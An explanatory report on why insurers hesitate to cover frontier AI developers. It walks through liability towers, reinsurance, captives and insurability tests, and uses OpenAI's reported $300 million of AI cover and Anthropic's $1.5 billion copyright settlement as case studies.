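# Why insurers hesitate to cover frontier AI developers, and how far cover falls short of potential claims

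## How liability insurance works and what limits its capacity

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build and supply the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like most large businesses, they buy liability insurance, which pays legal defence costs and damages when someone outside the business claims that it harmed them. They cannot buy as much of it as they want. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in Hindustan Times, quotes George Lewin-Smith, who runs the British AI insurer Testudo, as saying that billions of dollars of cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He said the biggest AI companies would buy that much and have the cash to pay for it.

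The buyers have plenty of money. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), Anthropic's market value was about $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day's trading, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But a company's market value is not a fund for paying claims. It reflects what investors would pay for the shares, and it could fall sharply after the kind of disaster that produces very large claims.

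Insurers that specialise in AI told the Journal that the largest developers are building up potential legal liabilities of tens, and possibly hundreds, of billions of dollars. Those insurers sell cover, so their figures deserve some caution. Even liabilities in the tens of billions would explain why developers ask for billions of dollars of cover.

Capacity is the amount of cover insurers are willing and financially able to offer for a risk. A developer's capacity gap is the difference between the claims it could face and the cover it can buy. A buyer's wealth does little to increase capacity.

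### From broker to reinsurer

Suppose a software company wants cover against claims that its products injured people. It goes first to a broker, who acts for the company, prepares a description of its business and takes it to insurers. At each insurer, an underwriter decides whether to accept the risk, on what terms and at what price. The company usually pays this price, called the premium, once a year.

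The underwriter also sets a limit, the most that the policy will pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by insurers, brokers and AI researchers, explains that a limit typically applies to all the claims in a policy year combined. If one claim uses up the limit, the insured company pays any later claim that year itself. The company also pays the first part of a loss, called the retention, before the insurance starts. A larger retention lowers the premium and gives the company a financial reason to prevent losses.

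Insurers are reluctant to risk a very large sum on one customer. For a large buyer, the broker therefore assembles a tower, a stack of policies from several insurers in which each policy, or layer, pays once the layer beneath is used up. The table shows a hypothetical tower with limits totalling $45 million above a $5 million retention.

| Part of the tower | Part of the loss it pays | Annual premium | Pays on a $38 million claim | Pays on a $120 million claim |
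|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's retention | First $5 million | None | $5 million | $5 million |
| Insurer A | $5 million to $15 million | $150,000 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Insurer B | $15 million to $30 million | $120,000 | $15 million | $15 million |
| Insurers C and D, half each | $30 million to $50 million | $100,000 | $8 million | $20 million |
| The company, uninsured | Above $50 million | None | Nothing | $70 million |

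Insurer A charges 1.5 cents for each dollar of its limit, while C and D charge half a cent because few claims will reach their layer. The company pays only its retention on the smaller claim, but it pays $75 million on the larger one even though every insurer in the tower pays its full limit.

Insurer A may not want to bear its whole $10 million, so it can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurance treaty covers a whole class of business, and facultative reinsurance covers one named risk. If A has a treaty that passes on half of every policy, the reinsurer receives half of the $150,000, less a commission, and repays A $5 million after either of the claims in the table. A owes the software company the full $10 million whether or not the reinsurer pays. If reinsurers won't cover a type of risk, A must either bear all of it or offer the company a smaller limit.

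### Pooling and the capital behind it

Insurer A collects $150,000 a year in premiums and could owe $10 million, about 67 years of premiums. Selling this policy makes sense only if A has sold many others like it.

Suppose each such policy has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a full $10 million claim in any year. With 100 policies, A collects $15 million and expects one claim. It will have no claims in more than a third of years, but in roughly one year in four it will have two or more, and the premiums will not cover them. With 10,000 policies, A collects $1.5 billion and expects 100 claims costing $1 billion. In about 19 years out of 20, there will be between 80 and 120 claims. Even 120 claims would cost $1.2 billion, which the premiums cover. With a hundred times as many policies, the number of claims varies only about ten times as much, so the variation is smaller relative to the total.

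This is the law of large numbers. Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, describe it as a central principle of insurance economics and say that it requires the pooled risks to be independent, so that one customer's claim does not make another's more likely. Insurers call losses correlated when they share a cause and tend to happen together. Adding policies then adds claims to the same bad year.

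Pooling also affects the price. Biener and colleagues divide a premium into expected losses, the insurer's expenses, and safety margins in case claims fluctuate around a correct estimate or the estimate itself is wrong. A bigger pool reduces the margin needed for fluctuation, but it doesn't help an insurer that has misjudged the odds.

An insurer holds money beyond its premiums because there are still years when claims are unusually high. Trout and colleagues distinguish reserves, which the insurer sets aside for claims it expects to pay, from risk capital, which absorbs losses beyond those. Regulators in Europe and the United States require insurers to hold a minimum amount of capital, typically enough to survive a year so bad that it is expected only once in 200 years.

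Two risks with the same average cost can require very different amounts of capital. A fleet of delivery vans might cause thousands of small accidents that cost close to $10 million in total every year. A chemical plant might have a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of a $1 billion accident, which also averages $10 million a year. For the vans, premiums of a little over $10 million will nearly always be enough. An insurer that took on the plant's whole risk would need almost $1 billion available from the first day, because the accident could happen before premiums had built up. If investors wanted a 10 per cent annual return for putting up $990 million, that return alone would cost $99 million a year, about ten times the expected loss. A large insurer can reduce this cost by using the same capital to support unrelated risks, but the plant will still be much more expensive to insure than the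 vans.

Jaffee and Russell (2005), in *Should Governments Provide Catastrophe Insurance?*, consider a flood that causes $50 billion of damage once a century, an expected cost of $500 million a year. They put the carrying capacity of American property and casualty insurers at about $400 billion at the time, so the industry could in principle pay for the flood. But American insurers sold cover against every major kind of catastrophe at one time or another, often cheaply, and then abruptly withdrew it after a disaster. Flood cover collapsed after the Mississippi floods of 1927, California earthquake cover after the Northridge earthquake, and Florida hurricane cover after Hurricane Andrew. By one calculation they cite, Andrew wiped out about ten years of insurers' earnings in Florida, and four hurricanes in 2004 wiped out another eleven.

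Insurers may stop selling cover even when the industry has enough money to pay claims. *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks*, an earlier paper by Jaffee and Russell, gives the main reason as insurers' inability to arrange the capital needed to settle a large loss. Their 2005 paper lists some of the obstacles. Investors worry that new money put into an insurer weakened by losses will go to old claims. American law taxes the interest on capital held for future disasters. Managers may also avoid catastrophe business because a single loss can spoil a quarter's results, although several studies found that insurers' share prices held up or rose after earthquakes.

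Jaffee and Russell conclude that private insurers should be able to cover catastrophes if they can charge a profitable price and raise money after a loss. Many insurers are less hopeful, and the conclusion assumes that someone can work out the profitable price. The industry's total capital doesn't show how much cover one customer can buy, because the same capital backs policies on homes, cars, factories and every other insured risk. Anthropic has warned investors that the industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

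### Six tests of insurability

Researchers still use criteria that Berliner published in 1982 to judge whether new kinds of risk are insurable. Biener and colleagues list nine criteria. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight and combines them into six: chance, assessability, independence, a bounded maximum loss, an affordable premium, and the absence of intent. It includes average loss size and the number of exposures under assessability, and policy limits under maximum loss.

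Chance means that nobody knows, when the policy begins, whether or when the loss will happen. Lightning striking a warehouse meets this test, but the gradual rusting of its roof does not, so the owner should budget for repairs instead of insuring against them.

To assess a risk, an insurer needs a basis for estimating how often losses will occur and how large they will be. Motor insurers have records of millions of collisions. Cyber insurers had much less data when Biener and colleagues studied their market, and they responded to the uncertainty with high deductibles and low maximum cover, which left the policies of little value to the businesses they were meant for. The mean of the 994 cyber losses in the study was about $40.5 million and the median about $1.9 million. A few enormous cases pulled up the mean, so it revealed little about a typical loss. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against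 AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) identifies the same lack of reliable data as a reason for insurers' doubts about large AI losses.

House fires in different towns are independent losses, whereas a river flood reaches a whole street of policyholders on the same night. Cyber risk appears to fall in between. In the cyber data, 16.8 per cent of incidents were connected to a loss at another firm, which suggests that most were separate events but does not rule out an attack that hits many firms together.

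The cost of rebuilding a house caps what an insurer can lose to a fire, but losses from a pandemic have no comparable cap. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly $20 trillion for American losses from COVID-19. An insurer can keep a risk bearable by writing a limit into the policy, which leaves the customer with any loss above it. Biener and colleagues calculate that a $50 million limit would have covered 92 per cent of their cyber cases in full, although the largest loss exceeded $13 billion. Each limit applies to only one policy, so an insurer with thousands of policies must still consider how many could pay out together.

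A premium must cover the insurer's expected losses and the cost of its capital, but still be low enough that the customer thinks it worth paying. Flood insurance in the United States shows how difficult this can be. The government's National Flood Insurance Program is subsidised by design, and Jaffee and Russell criticise it for not holding reserves that match the risk. Homeowners have been paying less than a private insurer would need to charge.

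The last test rules out deliberate losses. An owner who burns down their own factory cannot expect the fire insurer to pay. Leung and colleagues place moral hazard under the same heading. This is the tendency of insured people to take more risks because someone else will bear the cost. Retentions help reduce it because the customer still loses money when something goes wrong.

Adverse selection, one of Berliner's concerns, is not listed separately among the six. It occurs when an insurer cannot tell careful customers from careless ones and charges both the same price. The careful customers find the price too high and leave, so the remaining group is riskier than the insurer priced for. Berliner's longer list covers this under information asymmetry, where a customer knows more about the risk than the insurer does.

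Insurability lies on a spectrum, as Trout and colleagues put it, and depends partly on how much risk an insurer wants to take. Insurers sold flood cover before 1927, for example, even though flood losses were no more independent then than afterwards. An insurer may still cover a risk that does badly on one of these tests, but at a higher price or with a lower limit.

### The policies a developer ordinarily holds

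No single policy covers everything that could go wrong at a company. Brokers told the Journal that AI companies hold the usual corporate policies, including general liability and cyber insurance. David Halbreich, a lawyer at Reed Smith who represents policyholders, describes directors-and-officers and errors-and-omissions policies as essential for AI companies in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). Each policy answers a different kind of harm:

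- A general liability policy covers claims for injury, property damage and certain other harms such as defamation. It is the natural place to look when a person claims that a product physically hurt them.
- A technology errors-and-omissions policy covers customers' financial losses from faulty technology or services. A retailer that lost a week of orders because its supplier's software failed would bring this kind of claim.
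- A directors-and-officers policy covers claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it. Shareholders might allege, for example, that executives misled them about the company's prospects.
- A cyber policy covers a company's own costs after an attack, such as restoring data, lost profit and extortion payments. It also covers claims from people whose confidential information the company failed to protect.

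Leung and colleagues add three existing types of policy that could become involved in AI losses: media liability insurance, which deals with published content; employment practices insurance, which deals with claims such as discrimination at work; and crime insurance, which deals with theft and fraud.

These policies usually have separate limits. A company with $200 million of directors-and-officers cover and $50 million of general liability cover cannot use the $200 million for an injury claim. The sum of a developer's limits therefore overstates the cover available for any one lawsuit.

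The boundaries between policies are also unclear in places. If an AI model produced a false accusation against a business, the business might sue for defamation, a customer who relied on the accusation might sue for lost money, and shareholders might sue the directors for failing to prevent it. Leung and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty over AI cover to such overlaps, which insurers did not consider when they wrote the existing policies.

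Halbreich explains that errors-and-omissions and directors-and-officers policies are usually claims-made, which means they apply to claims brought during the policy period. General liability policies are commonly occurrence policies, which apply to harm that happened during the policy period, even if the claim comes later. If a product injures someone in 2026 and the lawsuit arrives in 2029, a 2026 occurrence policy can cover the claim. Under claims-made cover, the company would depend on the policy in force in 2029, which might cost more or cover less, and might not apply to conduct in 2026.

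This difference also affects capacity, because an insurer that sells occurrence cover has to hold money for lawsuits that haven't been filed yet and can no longer change the price it charged. Claims-made cover lets the insurer reconsider its terms each year, which shifts the uncertainty about future terms to the customer.

### Silent cover, affirmative cover and exclusions

A policy can treat AI in three ways. Silent cover is protection against AI losses under a policy that neither mentions nor excludes AI. Affirmative cover explicitly insures AI losses, on terms written for them. An exclusion removes a type of loss from the policy. If a general liability policy promises to pay for bodily injury but doesn't mention software or AI, and an AI product injures someone, the customer can argue that the policy covers injuries whatever their cause. The insurer may object that it never agreed to take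 on this risk.

Silent cover can turn out to be valid, but the parties may find out only in a dispute after a loss. Until then, the insurer has probably charged nothing for the AI risk and may not know how many of its policies contain it. According to the broker Aon, more than 90 per cent of the AI risk that insurers now cover is silent, Hindustan Times reported. An insurer can end its uncertainty by adding an exclusion, but the developer must then find affirmative cover elsewhere or bear the loss.

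Insurers faced a similar problem with cyberattacks. In *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017), Britain's insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, told firms to identify and manage both affirmative and "silent" cyber risk. After that year's NotPetya malware attack, the Lloyd's of London insurance market required property reinsurance treaties to state by 2020 whether they covered cyber losses. A dedicated cyber insurance market developed alongside the exclusions, but only after what Trout and colleagues call a decade of costly ambiguity. Insurers have now begun to add AI exclusions and sell specialist AI policies in much the same way.

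## OpenAI's reported $300 million of AI cover

On 8 October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle multibillion-dollar lawsuits. People familiar with OpenAI's policy told the newspaper that the company had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though another person said the figure was significantly lower. They all agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI would need if it lost the largest claims against it, according to a Reuters summary, *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (Dey, 2025). Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

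Some outlets lost details when they retold the story. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) called Aon, which worked for OpenAI on the purchase, an insurer. Aon was acting as a broker, and the insurers it approached, probably several of them in a tower, would pay any claims. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* put the cover at about $300 million and did not mention the person who disputed that figure. It is safer to treat $300 million as a ceiling.

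How much of the $300 million one lawsuit could use depends on which policies make up the total. If it is the limit of a single AI policy, one lawsuit could use all of it, but if it adds up the limits of several policies, a lawsuit could draw on only some of them. OpenAI also has traditional business insurance, which might pay for some AI claims as silent cover. The Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) reported that OpenAI's June 2026 application to list its shares was confidential, so it did not clear up publicly which policies make up the total.

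### How far $300 million would go

The reported maximum of $300 million is one fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement. If OpenAI faced a claim of that size and its policy covered it, the insurers would pay $300 million and OpenAI would pay the other $1.2 billion. OpenAI would then have no AI cover left for other claims in the same policy year. The same cover would pay 1 per cent of $30 billion in liabilities, a figure within the range that AI insurers described to the Wall Street Journal.

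OpenAI has also grown since it bought the policy. It said in March 2026 that its revenue was $2 billion a month, according to the Los Angeles Times, so $300 million is less than five days' revenue. By June it had more than 900 million users a week, or about 33 cents of cover per user. An insurer usually fixes the limit for a year, while a developer can add many millions of users in that time. Insurance and AI industry insiders told the Journal that, for this reason, claims could outpace the limits on developers' traditional policies.

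Companies in some other industries have bought much more cover. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian power company, had about $1.4 billion of liability cover for wildfires in November 2018, more than four times OpenAI's reported maximum. That month, its equipment started a fire that destroyed the town of Paradise. The cover was still far too little, and PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. It later agreed to a settlement worth $13.5 billion with the victims of that fire and several earlier ones.

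PG&E's tower shows that insurers can provide more than $1 billion of liability cover to one company, even for a risk that can produce a catastrophic loss, so $300 million is not a general industry limit per customer. But a broker needs many willing insurers to build a tower that large. The reinsurer Munich Re told the Journal that it offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. A broker would need 28 policies of that size to match PG&E's tower and 40 to reach $2 billion, but only a few insurers sell cover specifically for AI.

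### What brokers and insurers say about capacity

Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, told the Financial Times, "We don't yet have enough capacity for [model] providers," meaning companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Asianet Newsable reported that he was speaking broadly for the insurance sector and that Aon declined to comment on individual companies. Kalinich did not confirm the $300 million figure.

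Aon earns money by arranging insurance, so it benefits when companies worry that they have too little. But clients hire brokers to find cover, and Kalinich was admitting that brokers could not find enough, which makes his statement more credible than a sales pitch.

The Decoder also relayed the newspaper's finding that insurers feared "nuclear verdicts", exceptionally large damages awards, against young technology companies. Such awards make it hard to choose a safe limit. An insurer might expect a type of claim to settle for $20 million and then see a jury award $500 million. That would use up a whole $300 million tower, including the upper layers that insurers had priced cheaply.

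A year later, in October 2026, Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance brokerage arm, told the Journal that there was still "too little capacity in every aspect" of the risk created by the AI capital boom. He added that this was changing.

Studer was talking about more than developers' liability, because the boom includes the construction of data centres, whose owners need insurance for buildings, equipment and interrupted work. Insurers are competing for this business, which Aon has called "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity", according to Hindustan Times. Marsh has a stake in it too. In January 2026 it added significant capacity to Nimbus, its insurance facility for large data-centre projects, according to Insurance Journal. An insurer that will cover a data centre against fire may still refuse to cover a developer against claims that its chatbot harmed someone, so growth in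 data-centre insurance is weak evidence that developers' capacity gap is shrinking.

Semafor compares AI developers' position with the early cyber insurance market, which offers some precedent for growth in liability cover. After large losses in the 2010s, cyber insurers raised premiums, narrowed their cover and used better risk models. If AI insurers do the same, developers may get higher limits, but the policies could cost more and cover fewer kinds of claim.

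George Lewin-Smith, the head of Testudo, went further than Studer, telling the Journal that developers wanted billions of dollars of cover and could not get it. He probably knows what insurers will sell, but his account of what developers want is second-hand. He also benefits if people believe that wealthy customers are waiting, because that could help Testudo attract capital from insurers and investors.

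All three men work for businesses that earn money when companies buy insurance, but buyers have described a similar shortage. The people who discussed OpenAI's policy disagreed about its size but agreed that it was inadequate. National Law Review reports that Anthropic has told investors it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on commercially reasonable terms, or at all.

### Self-insurance and captives

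A company that cannot buy enough insurance, or dislikes the price, can self-insure, which means planning to pay the losses itself. In the simplest form, it sets aside enough money to cover its estimated future claims and pays them from that fund. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had considered doing this with investors' money. Anthropic has already had to use some of its own money because its insurance did not fully cover its copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

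OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Bermuda, which licenses many captives, distinguishes between those with one owner and those owned by several unrelated companies. A single-owner captive there may cover only the risks of its owner and the owner's affiliates, according to *Bermuda Licensed 9 New Captive Insurance Companies in 2025* (2026).

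A developer would set up and use a single-owner captive in roughly this order:

1. It decides which losses the captive will cover and estimates how much they could cost.
2. It chooses a jurisdiction, such as Bermuda or Vermont, and obtains an insurance licence from the regulator there.
3. It gives the captive enough capital to satisfy the regulator and support the planned limit.
4. The captive issues a policy to the developer, and the developer pays it premiums.
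5. When someone brings a covered claim, the captive pays up to the limit. If there are few claims, the unspent premiums stay in the captive and still belong to the developer's group.

Kinion (2023), in a presentation on the website of Oklahoma's insurance regulator, writes that companies can use captives to control costs, get cover that is otherwise hard to find and design their own rules for preventing losses. They can also avoid some premium taxes and keep the profit that an outside insurer would have made. American companies increasingly used captives for liability insurance from the 1970s to the 1990s, and most of those that formed captives in this period were large and publicly traded.

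OpenAI's interest in captives appears to be serious. In an undated job advertisement, *Head of Insurance and Risk Management*, OpenAI seeks someone to "establish and lead" its global insurance function. The new manager would lead the evaluation of captives, including whether one is feasible, where to base it and how much capital to give it. OpenAI also wants candidates to have substantial experience of setting up and managing captives. The advertisement does not show that OpenAI has decided to form one.

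#### A $500 million captive and a $2 billion judgment

Suppose a developer puts $500 million into a captive, which issues a policy with a $500 million limit. A court later orders the developer to pay $2 billion for losses that the policy covers. The captive pays $500 million and the developer pays the other $1.5 billion, so together they lose $2 billion. The developer would have lost the same amount if it had kept the $500 million and never formed the captive.

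The captive has moved money within the group, and nobody outside it has taken on any of the loss. A single-owner captive has only one customer, so it cannot pool risks as an ordinary insurer does, and it has no other customers' premiums to help pay for the developer's losses in a bad year.

Reinsurance lets the captive offer a higher limit. Suppose the captive spends $50 million of its money on reinsurance that will pay $500 million once the captive has paid the first $450 million of a loss. It can then offer the developer a limit of $950 million. The table compares the two arrangements, using an invented price for the reinsurance and ignoring tax and running costs.

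| After a $2 billion judgment | Captive without reinsurance | Captive with reinsurance |
|---|---|---|
| Captive has already paid for reinsurance | Nothing | $50 million |
| Captive pays towards the judgment | $500 million | $450 million |
| Reinsurers pay | Nothing | $500 million |
| Developer pays directly | $1.5 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Total cost to the developer and captive | $2 billion | $1.55 billion |

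Reinsurance saves the group $450 million in this case, after the premium. In a year without a claim, it costs the group the $50 million premium. In return, the reinsurers take on part of the risk, as insurers in a tower would.

So a captive's owner still needs outside capacity to spread the risk. A captive may make that capacity easier to obtain, because it can deal directly with reinsurers, and they may be more willing to provide cover when the developer's own money will pay the first $450 million. But a reinsurer that refuses to cover AI liability through an ordinary insurer could refuse a captive for the same reasons.

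A captive without reinsurance still has some uses. The developer sets money aside while business is good and cannot easily spend it on chips or salaries later. If the developer ran out of cash, people with covered claims might still recover money from the captive, so they would be better protected than if the developer had only promised to pay claims from its general funds.

These benefits depend on funding the captive before the loss. If the developer paid in $100 million a year, the captive would need five years to build up $500 million, ignoring investment returns. If a court ruled against the developer at the end of the second year, the captive would hold only $200 million. The developer can avoid this delay by contributing the full amount at the start, but it immediately loses the use of that money. It could also try to raise money from investors after a judgment, but this would be hardest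 after a serious AI accident, when investors might doubt the whole business.

Several developers could share a captive. If five contributed $500 million each, the captive would have $2.5 billion, enough to pay a $2 billion judgment against any one of them. This spreads the risk, but it works much less well if all five face similar claims at once, for example because they trained their models on the same books. Two $2 billion judgments would exhaust the fund and leave $1.5 billion unpaid.

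### Scarce supply or weak demand

OpenAI's policy may be small because insurers would not sell it more cover, or because OpenAI did not think more cover was worth the price. EconoFact supports the first explanation, writing that OpenAI had not been able to buy as much cover as its litigation might require. The statements from Kalinich, Studer and Lewin-Smith also support it. OpenAI's interest in a captive is consistent with both explanations, because companies form captives to save money as well as to replace cover they cannot buy.

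A refused offer would be better evidence than any of these of whether supply or demand limited OpenAI's cover. Supply would clearly be the obstacle if insurers had refused to sell OpenAI $2 billion of cover at a high price, while demand would matter more if they had offered that amount and OpenAI had rejected the premium. Companies and brokers normally keep such negotiations private.

Developers have reasons to limit how much cover they buy. The first is that they can pay many claims themselves. A $2 billion judgment would equal OpenAI's monthly revenue in March 2026. Premiums exceed the expected cost of claims, so a company that can comfortably absorb a loss may prefer to go without cover and save the difference.

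Large companies often buy insurance anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) attributes this partly to the services that come with a policy. Insurers are experienced in handling claims and preventing losses, and buying that expertise may be cheaper for a company than building it. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but the explanation comes from wider research on why large businesses buy insurance.

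Developers also have less spare cash than their fundraising suggests. OpenAI had raised more than $185 billion by June 2026, but the Los Angeles Times reported that it was not close to making a profit and would reportedly burn through more than $100 billion by 2029. It needs much of its money for chips, data centres and staff, and a $20 billion judgment would equal ten months of its revenue at the March 2026 rate. Insurance against such a loss could be valuable even to a company that could pay $2 billion without much trouble.

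Bankruptcy weakens demand for insurance against still larger losses. Shareholders can lose the value of their shares, but they do not normally have to pay a company's remaining debts. Trout uses "judgment-proofness" to describe a company having too few assets to cover its potential liabilities. Such a company has less reason to prevent the largest losses, or to insure against them, because other people will bear part of the cost.

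Suppose, for example, that a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage, and that the company would be worth $50 billion at that point if it owed nothing. Full insurance would cost at least $2 billion a year, the expected amount of the claims. Without insurance, shareholders would lose at most $50 billion in a disaster, an expected loss of at most $500 million a year. Full cover would therefore cost them at least four times the loss it spared them. The insurance would benefit victims, who would otherwise absorb the other $150 billion, but they do not decide whether the developer buys it.

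The very high valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic reduce this problem, because their shareholders have more to lose, but do not remove it. A disaster that produced $200 billion of claims could also drive away customers, bring new restrictions and destroy much of the company's value before any court awarded damages. Developers may also expect the government to rescue them, or be too confident that no disaster will happen. Trout lists both among the things that can distort a company's decisions about risk, and finds signs of overconfidence in the AI industry.

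A developer may also buy a small policy to reassure regulators and investors. Hindustan Times reports that insurers are selling specialist policies to the largest AI companies partly for this purpose. Before agreeing to cover a model, underwriters often run simulations to estimate how frequently it will make errors. If they then put money at risk, this shows that someone outside the company has examined the model and found at least part of the risk acceptable. A $50 million policy can provide this reassurance even if the developer could easily pay a claim of that size itself.

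A captive provides much less of it, because the developer's own subsidiary is assessing the developer. Trout proposes that governments require developers to insure against catastrophic risks and bar them from using pure captives to meet the requirement.

The balance between supply and demand probably changes with the size of the loss. Developers can handle claims of a few hundred million dollars without insurance, though they may buy some cover for the services and reassurance. Claims from about a billion to tens of billions of dollars could seriously damage a developer without bankrupting it, so developers have the most reason to insure against losses of this size, and scarce supply probably explains most of the gap in cover. For larger claims, insurers can offer even less cover, and developers have less reason to buy it because much of the loss would fall on other people.

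## Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement

In August 2024, the authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in a federal court in California for copying their books without permission. A year later the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known recovery in an American copyright case. The claim arose from how Anthropic had collected books, not from an injury or a software failure, and insurers find that kind of loss especially hard to cover.

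### Lawful training and pirated books

To build a central library of digital books, Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from two websites, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup considered whether this was fair use, which American copyright law allows without the owner's permission. Courts ask, among other things, whether the new use is transformative, meaning that it does something different from the original work, and whether it harms the original's market. *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), by the law firm Sher Tremonte, explains that Alsup judged each use separately. He found that training the Claude models on books was "exceedingly transformative" and compared it to a person reading books and remembering their themes and style. Scanning the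 purchased books was also fair use, but keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic could have bought those books, so the pirated copies replaced sales.

Alsup did not decide whether a company may pirate a book purely to train a model on it. He did not need to, because Anthropic had kept copies that it no longer planned to use for training. Anthropic later stated in the settlement that none of its commercially released models was trained on the two pirated collections. An underwriter who tested Claude could therefore have missed this liability.

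The ruling does not bind other courts, and the settlement means no appeals court will review it. Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same district, ruled for Meta that month in a similar case, but wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

### The class and the settlement terms

Three authors suing alone could have recovered money only for their own books. In July 2025, Alsup let them represent a class, a group of people whose similar claims can be resolved in one lawsuit. The class covered books that Anthropic had downloaded from the two websites, but only if they had a standard book or Amazon identification number and their owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. Owners need timely registration to claim fixed damages without proving a loss. The final list contained 482,460 works, far fewer than the seven million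 pirated copies.

Anthropic asked an appeals court to review the decision to certify the class. The request was still pending when the two sides reached a preliminary settlement on 26 August 2025, about three months before the trial was due to begin.

The settlement requires Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion plus interest and destroy the pirated files. According to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*, Anthropic will pay in four instalments, the last due in September 2027. In return, the class gives up claims over Anthropic's past acquisition and copying of the listed books. Its members can still sue over text that Claude produces, anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards, and books not on the list.

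Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). By April, copyright owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the listed works. The novelist Courtney Milan calculated that about $3,127 would remain for each claimed work after legal fees of $101.6 million and other costs. Authors generally split this equally with their publisher if the publishing contract is still in force, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

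Three law firms appealed in August for a share of the legal fees, and one class member appealed over the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. The appeals did not stop the first payments. Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026) reports that the official settlement website scheduled them for the week of 23 November, at about 70 per cent of each award, and that Milan said she had received hers. Publishers Lunch (2026) reported that Anthropic had deposited $1.05 billion by September and still owed $450 million.

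### From $362 million to $72 billion

American copyright law lets owners choose statutory damages, a sum for each infringed work that does not depend on what the owner lost. The sum is normally between $750 and $30,000. Wilful infringement raises only the maximum, to $150,000. In federal courts in California, infringement is wilful if the infringer knew about it or recklessly disregarded the owner's rights.

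The table applies these rates to the 482,460 works in the class. The last column compares each total with $300 million, the most AI cover OpenAI is reported to have, assuming a policy of that size covered the claim.

| Damages per work | Basis | Total | Share that $300 million would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750 | Usual minimum | $362 million | 83 per cent |
| $3,000 | Approximate settlement rate | $1.45 billion | 21 per cent |
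| $30,000 | Maximum for ordinary infringement | $14.5 billion | 2 per cent |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion | 0.4 per cent |

Anthropic could have bought every book on the list for about $7 million, assuming $15 a copy. The minimum damages are 50 times that amount, and the maximum is 10,000 times.

A finding of wilfulness would have raised the most that Anthropic could owe from $14.5 billion to $72.4 billion. The jury would then have chosen a figure within the range. For the same downloads, the bill would have been $362 million if the jury had found ordinary infringement and awarded the minimum, or $24 billion if it had found wilful infringement and awarded $50,000 a work. Because Anthropic settled, no jury decided whether it had acted wilfully.

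Class certification increased the potential damages even more. If the three authors had sued alone over ten of the books, they could have won at most $1.5 million.

Some news coverage put the possible damages much higher, in the hundreds of billions of dollars (The Indian Express, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*; Thubron, *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*). The final list has too few works to support this. Even at $150,000 per work, damages of $200 billion would require more than 1.3 million works.

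Courts were also unlikely to uphold a verdict near $72 billion. Several authors objected that $1.5 billion was too little, and Martínez-Olguín replied that a multibillion-dollar verdict would also have carried risks for the class. Courts have questioned whether very large total awards of statutory damages violate a defendant's right to due process. Alsup had noted that $750 per work was the most common award in copyright cases, so the authors obtained about four times that amount.

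Still, an underwriter has to consider the whole range. Knowing what happened in a car accident usually gives a fair idea of the cost, but even if an underwriter knew exactly which books a developer had copied, the possible bill could vary by a factor of 200.

### Why copyright claims fit insurance badly

The first obstacle is the wording of ordinary policies. The standard American general liability policy excludes copyright infringement unless it occurs in the customer's own advertising. Some technology errors-and-omissions and media policies cover copyright claims, but they often exclude deliberate infringement. Media policies would also fit this case poorly because Anthropic's liability came from storing books rather than publishing them.

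California also limits what an insurer may agree to cover. Under section 533 of the state's Insurance Code, an insurer "is not liable for a loss caused by the wilful act of the insured", although it can be liable for the insured's negligence. Courts treat this rule as part of every policy that California law governs, so a developer cannot remove it by paying a higher premium.

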